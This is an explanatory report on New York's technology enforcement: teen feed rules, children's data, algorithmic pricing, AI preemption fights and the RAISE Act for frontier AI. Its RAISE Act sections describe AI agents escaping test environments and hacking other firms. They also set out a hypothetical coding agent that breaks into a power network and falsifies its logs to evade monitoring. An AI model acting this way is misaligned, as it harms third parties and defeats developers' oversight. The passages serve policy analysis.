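Today, a video app can track which clips a 15-year-old in Buffalo finishes, use that to choose the next ones, and send her an alert about a new clip at 1 a.m. From January 25, the app must check her age before showing her a feed chosen this way. If it can't establish that she is an adult, she will see posts from the accounts she follows, in a set order such as newest first. The overnight alerts about the feed will stop, but she can still search for anything on the app.

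If a teenager wants the personalized feed back, she has to ask for it. The app must tell her that the law requires a parent's consent, and get her agreement before contacting the parent. It must then tell the parent that she can use the service without that feed. The parent can agree to the feed, the overnight alerts, both or neither, and can withdraw consent later (Hughes, 2026, *New NYS law aims to block kids from personalized social media feeds*). If the parent refuses, the app cannot deny her access. On Instagram, the two-hour limit and overnight block from the settlement would apply as well. The biggest difference between the settlement and the law is that Meta agreed to offer teenagers a feed without personalization, whereas New York makes that feed the default.

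### Objections to the rules

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to age checks mainly on behalf of adults. A platform cannot identify which users are minors without checking everyone. In comments to James's office, EFF (2024) argued that age checks make it harder to browse anonymously and will deter people who do not want to give a website intimate personal information. It also argued that better technology cannot fix these problems.

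The final rules address part of the complaint by requiring platforms to collect as little data as possible for age checks and barring them from using it for anything else. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) describes a check that needs only an email address. The checking company compares the address with records from lenders and utilities to estimate the user's age. Users don't have to upload a passport, but a company that can trace where an email address has been used knows a good deal about its owner. Platforms must also keep records of users' age status for at least five years.

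Other groups accepted the aim but asked for stronger safeguards. EPIC (2025) recommended them for privacy and speech. KGI (2025), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, wanted James to require zero-knowledge proofs once phone makers widely support them. These cryptographic proofs let a user show she is over 18 without revealing her name or birthday. They would address much of EFF's privacy concern, but adults would still have to pass a check before seeing lawful speech.

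The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), an industry group, argues that the First Amendment protects choosing and ordering posts as editorial discretion, and that calling a feed "addictive" does not change this. The Supreme Court supported the general idea in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024, when it treated a platform's curation of posts as expression, but it left open whether the same holds for a feed that responds only to how users behave. A feed that applies a platform's standards looks more like an editor's work than one that shows a child more of whatever held their attention.

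NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, also raises practical objections in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*. It says that no platform can measure the 20 percent threshold in advance and that annual testing will burden small services most. The first objection seems weak for the largest platforms, which closely track how people spend time on their apps, but it is stronger for a service near the threshold, which could cross it unintentionally.

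James's office responded to the general objection when it proposed the rules. It said Instagram and other platforms had already begun checking ages, which demonstrated the "technical and financial feasibility" of doing so, according to WIND-AM's *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape*. The office added that voluntary checks had not protected minors as well as the act requires. This answers the complaint about cost better than the one about speech. The state's best point on speech is that the act removes no post from any platform, and a child can still search for a post or follow its author.

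NetChoice sued James in federal court in Manhattan on November 23, 2026, asking the court to block enforcement before the rules take effect. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026) reports that the group argues the safeguards still create barriers for adults and could keep minors from information they would otherwise see. Ten days earlier, NetChoice had separately challenged a New York law that requires warning labels on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes that law as forcing websites to speak for the state.

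NetChoice has won injunctions against other states' laws, but the closest precedent favors James. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a similar law on addictive feeds, though that ruling does not bind courts in New York. James also led other states in filing a friend-of-the-court brief, *Brief for the States of New York et al. as Amici Curiae*, in later California litigation brought by TikTok.

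### Children's data and the Kids Online Safety Act

New York passed the Child Data Protection Act alongside the SAFE for Kids Act, and James supported both. The Child Data Protection Act covers a much wider range of online services than the SAFE for Kids Act and limits what they may do with the data of anyone under 18. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform New York Children’s Privacy Rulemaking Processes* describes the services' main duties, which are to collect only necessary data, restrict sales of it, and respect "age flags", device signals that the user is a minor. James's office enforces the act, which took effect in June 2025.

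James also supports the federal Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it. EFF opposes it because it expects platforms to avoid liability by removing lawful posts on difficult subjects. About two months after the Meta deal, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to do more for children online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

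### Algorithmic pricing

Companies can use the same kind of personal data to set prices. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, part of the 2025 state budget, allows this but requires a business to display a notice beside the price that reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." A website that charges a customer more because of her past purchases must show the notice, but a shop that raises the price of umbrellas for everyone when it rains does not have to. The act exempts some businesses, including insurers. It also exempts ride-hailing fares that use location only to calculate a trip's distance and time.

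The National Retail Federation sued James in July 2025, before the act took effect. It argued that the notice was compelled speech and would alarm customers even when an algorithm was giving them a discount. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October. He found the notice factual, and a 1985 Supreme Court decision generally allows states to make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell. The federation appealed. James had agreed not to enforce the act while the judge considered the case, so enforcement did not begin until November 10, 2025.

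She can seek up to $1,000 for each violation, but must first send the business a notice to stop. In her first prominent use of the law, her office wrote to Instacart, a grocery delivery company, in January 2026 to request information. Consumer Reports and other researchers had found that Instacart showed shoppers different prices for the same item, sometimes 23 percent apart. Instacart had ended these price tests in December and said they were random rather than based on personal data. If so, the act did not require Instacart to notify shoppers, who would have had no way of knowing that others were paying less.

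### Facial recognition at Madison Square Garden

In an early case about automated decisions, Madison Square Garden Entertainment, which runs the arena and Radio City Music Hall, began using facial recognition in 2022 to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it. The ban covered everyone at about 90 firms, including people who had no part in the lawsuits. One lawyer had to wait outside while her daughter's Girl Scout troop watched a Christmas show.

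James's office wrote to Madison Square Garden in January 2023, warning that the policy might violate civil rights laws and discourage lawyers from taking cases against the company. The office also warned that facial recognition can be less accurate for women and people of color. It asked the company to justify the policy and explain how it prevented discrimination. The company responded publicly that the ban was lawful, applied only during active litigation, and was not meant to stop anyone from suing.

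James does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or settlement over the ban, and she had little legal basis for challenging it. New York has no general statute on businesses' use of facial recognition, and the civil rights provision that lawyers invoked in their suits guarantees ticket holders entry to theaters and concerts but not to sports events. In 2023, an appeals court threw out an order requiring the company to admit some of those lawyers, holding that the provision allowed them to seek money but not an injunction.

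## Federal preemption and the enforcement of New York's frontier AI law

New York can keep its rules on chatbots, feeds and pricing only as long as Congress leaves states free to regulate AI. Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, could take away James's power to enforce those rules.

State attorneys general asked for a continuing role as early as June 2023, when a bipartisan group of 23 sent comments on AI accountability to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy. They favored rules scaled to risk, with independent standards for testing, audits and disclosure. They were willing to accept a federal AI law if it gave them "concurrent" authority, meaning the power to enforce it in court alongside a federal agency. They already have this power under the federal children's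 privacy law they used against Meta.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* reports that 40 attorneys general, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, urged Congress to drop the measure. James and the other signers called it "irresponsible" to stop the states while Congress itself failed to act.

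The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it. Senate Republicans then rewrote the provision so that states enforcing AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) credits the attorneys general with the defeat. Their letter probably helped, because it showed senators that Republican attorneys general opposed the idea, but governors and state legislators had lobbied against it too.

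### The November 2025 letter

That fall, Republican leaders in Congress considered putting a similar ban into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. On November 25, James and the attorneys general of North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire responded with a second letter to congressional leaders. NAAG (2025) lists all four as leads, so this letter is better evidence of James's own views than the one in May. Thirty-six attorneys general signed, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, just enough for the letter to go out on the association's letterhead. Arkansas and Virginia had signed the May letter but did not sign this one.

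JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quotes the attorneys general's opening concerns about scams, "delusional generative AI outputs" and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways". The attorneys general considered children and older people especially vulnerable. James raised the same harms again two weeks later, when she announced the December letter to chatbot companies.

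Their next point was that Congress had passed no comprehensive protection against these harms, so state law was the main defense. NAAG summarizes the laws they had in mind, which

- ban AI-made explicit material and deceptive deepfakes;
- prohibit the deception of voters and consumers;
- protect renters from algorithms that set rents;
- block spam calls and texts;
- require companies to disclose when people are dealing with AI; and
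- protect people's identities from use in false endorsements.

They added that twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. Most of these laws apply ordinary consumer protection to a new technology, and a broad moratorium could have suspended them along with any rules for the most advanced models.

The attorneys general also argued that states can respond to new risks faster than Congress. New York's record supports this. Its AI companion law took effect the same year Hochul put it in the budget, while the Kids Online Safety Act has stalled in Congress.

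The attorneys general ended by offering to work with Congress on "a substantive effort", according to MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025). This fits the 2023 comments, since the signers opposed a blanket ban rather than federal regulation itself. James went further in her own statement. She wanted each state to be free to pass and enforce "its own AI regulations" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Read literally, that leaves little room for any federal law that replaces state rules, even a strong one.

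### The case for a national standard

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have all called for national AI standards, according to Insurance Journal. A developer usually offers one model across the country and cannot easily build a different version for each state. Complying with fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and audits would be a serious expense for a startup, though a more manageable one for Google. Companies would follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so legislators in Albany or Sacramento would make policy for people who cannot vote them out. A White House official made this argument to Newsday: "The most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) also reports Trump's warning that excessive regulation would benefit China, whose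 companies compete with American ones to build the best models.

This case is strongest for the most advanced models. Harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would cross state borders, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and technical experts that no state can match. The case is weaker for most of the laws the attorneys general listed, since a ban on sexual deepfakes puts little burden on a model's developer. It is also an argument for a national standard, which a moratorium does not provide.

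### The executive order and the 2026 bills

Congress passed the defense bill in December 2025 without the ban. Matsui (2025) and other House members had already objected to the idea in a November 26 letter to congressional leaders. Trump turned to an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which he signed on December 11. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws "inconsistent" with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some of those states' broadband money.

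JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not itself preempt state law and that any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. The Task Force would have to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the state law. Without a federal AI statute to rely on, it might argue that a state is unduly burdening interstate commerce. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, therefore overstates the order's effect by describing it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws.

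A new federal law would be a more serious threat to New York's law. The main proposal of 2026 is the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws and authorize $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress in June to oppose it. Fox-Sowell reports that it was still a discussion draft in mid-November, with plans to split it into several bills. A separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or fully shut down their AI systems.

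Spangler's September article and Fox-Sowell's November article both discuss the executive order, but neither mentions a Justice Department suit against a New York AI law. If the Task Force sues, most likely over the RAISE Act, James's office will have to defend the law.

### What the RAISE Act requires

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to change it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes were large enough to make descriptions of the first version misleading. *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) lists a new revenue threshold, lower penalties and a new oversight office. The earlier text banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to an article from PYMNTS.

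| | June 2025 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for the strictest duties | Cost of the computing used in training | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| State offices that receive safety documents | Attorney general and homeland security division | DIGIT |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

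The final version of the act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the act's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates. The act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

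The act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

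A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also summarize its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text for five years.

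Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it. California's similar law allows 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

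- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

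These definitions leave out many near misses. Spangler mentions several cases in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If nobody was hurt, a similar case in 2027 might have to be reported only if the agent had also deceived its developer and shown an increased risk of catastrophe. The theft of a model's weights would not count until someone was injured, even though the thief could use the weights for years.

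### DIGIT and the attorney general

The act splits oversight between two offices. DIGIT, part of the Department of Financial Services, handles daily oversight. It registers large developers, charges them for its costs, and receives incident reports, including reports from the public. Large developers must also send it a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The incident reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public will see an annual report with anonymized information starting in 2028.

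DIGIT can write rules, including ones that require more disclosure, and can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that DIGIT's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, a deputy director whose appointment Hochul announced on September 21. He previously ran compliance at an AI security company. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until January 1 to register.

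James handles the more serious violations. She can sue a large developer that

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance;
- fails to report an incident; or
- breaks its own safety framework.

Private citizens cannot sue under the act. A court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the rule covers, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's sales. The penalties would be minor for the largest developers, so the publicity and the documents disclosed in a lawsuit may deter them more.

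This section of the act does not let James seek penalties against smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents, and it does not mention injunctions. She may be able to fill both gaps with section 63(12), which allows her to seek court orders over repeated illegal acts. The act leaves remedies under other laws intact.

### From an incident to a lawsuit

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model as a coding agent in its Manhattan office. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers discover that the agent has broken into a power company's network and falsified its own logs to hide the break-in, though nobody was testing it for deception. The company now has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so it must report to DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly,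 and state whether it involved internal use.

At noon on Tuesday, the engineers realize that the break-in could cut power to a hospital. The company must alert the police or another suitable authority by noon on Wednesday, and its report to DIGIT is still due on Thursday. DIGIT would review the report and consider passing it to James.

Now suppose executives decide the incident was minor and don't report it. They also skip the outside review that their published framework promises after such an incident, and announce that their models have never evaded monitoring. In April, an engineer tells James's office what happened. The office subpoenas the logs and internal messages, finds that staff understood the danger on Monday, and sues in state court over the missing report, the failure to follow the framework, and the false statement. If the court counts these as one first violation and two later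 ones, it can impose at most $7 million in penalties.

The company would probably argue that the break-in did not materially increase catastrophic risk, so it had nothing to report. The act also permits reasonable statements made in good faith, and the company could defend its announcement as one. The case would then depend largely on the engineers' messages to each other that week.

### How much discretion officials have

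In an alert to AI workers, described in *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), James's office said it helped draft the RAISE Act. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. It is hard to tell how much of the final text came from James's lawyers, especially after the governor's changes.

One criticism of the law is that its vagueness leaves too much to the judgment of officials. Hochul raised a similar concern when she signed the bill. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objected to the "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in the version passed in June 2025. The objection was fair, because a developer deciding whether to release a model would have had to guess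 what James, and later a judge, would consider an "unreasonable" risk.

The criticism is much less persuasive against the final version. The amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. Each large developer now writes its own framework, and James can hold the developer to it. She cannot use the act to block a model just because she thinks it is too dangerous, and a court sets the penalty. Officials keep some discretion, but most of it belongs to DIGIT, which can add reporting duties and decides which reports James sees.

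The amendments created a different weakness. The act requires a framework to cover ten subjects in detail but sets no minimum level of safety, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could violate. Copying California's definitions also only partly resolves the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a developer that has to meet both states' deadlines will plan around New York's 72-hour deadline.

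### The call for whistleblowers

James depends on DIGIT or a company insider to learn about a hidden incident. In mid-September 2026, her office urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through its whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous. Anyone with inside knowledge could respond to the alert, which did not name a company or an investigation.

The RAISE Act was not yet in force, so the office pointed to laws it could already use. These include the SHIELD Act's data security rules and federal laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits hacking. The office can use the federal laws through its general power over illegal business conduct. It might therefore bring a case over an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems, even if the incident falls outside the RAISE Act's definitions. But the hacking law generally requires intent, and a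 company could argue that it never meant its agent to break in.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Workers would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which bars employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial danger to the public.

### ASSET

On November 17, 2026, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) also lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among the unit's subjects.

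The unit belongs to the Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology. Cristy Phillips, previously the division's special counsel, heads it. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) describes the other laws the office can use in AI cases, including the rules on AI companions, intimate deepfakes and synthetic performers, and the coming restrictions on chatbot features for children. ASSET gives James no new legal powers, but it gives her a team that can specialize in reading safety frameworks and incident logs, which few consumer protection lawyers have had to do.

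James announced ASSET about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, and was still hiring its staff. Fox-Sowell cites a November survey of state technology officials in which 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge in overseeing AI. The survey was about how states manage their own use of AI, but ASSET may have an even harder time recruiting, because it needs people who can question a frontier developer's engineers, and those people would also be candidates for jobs at such companies.
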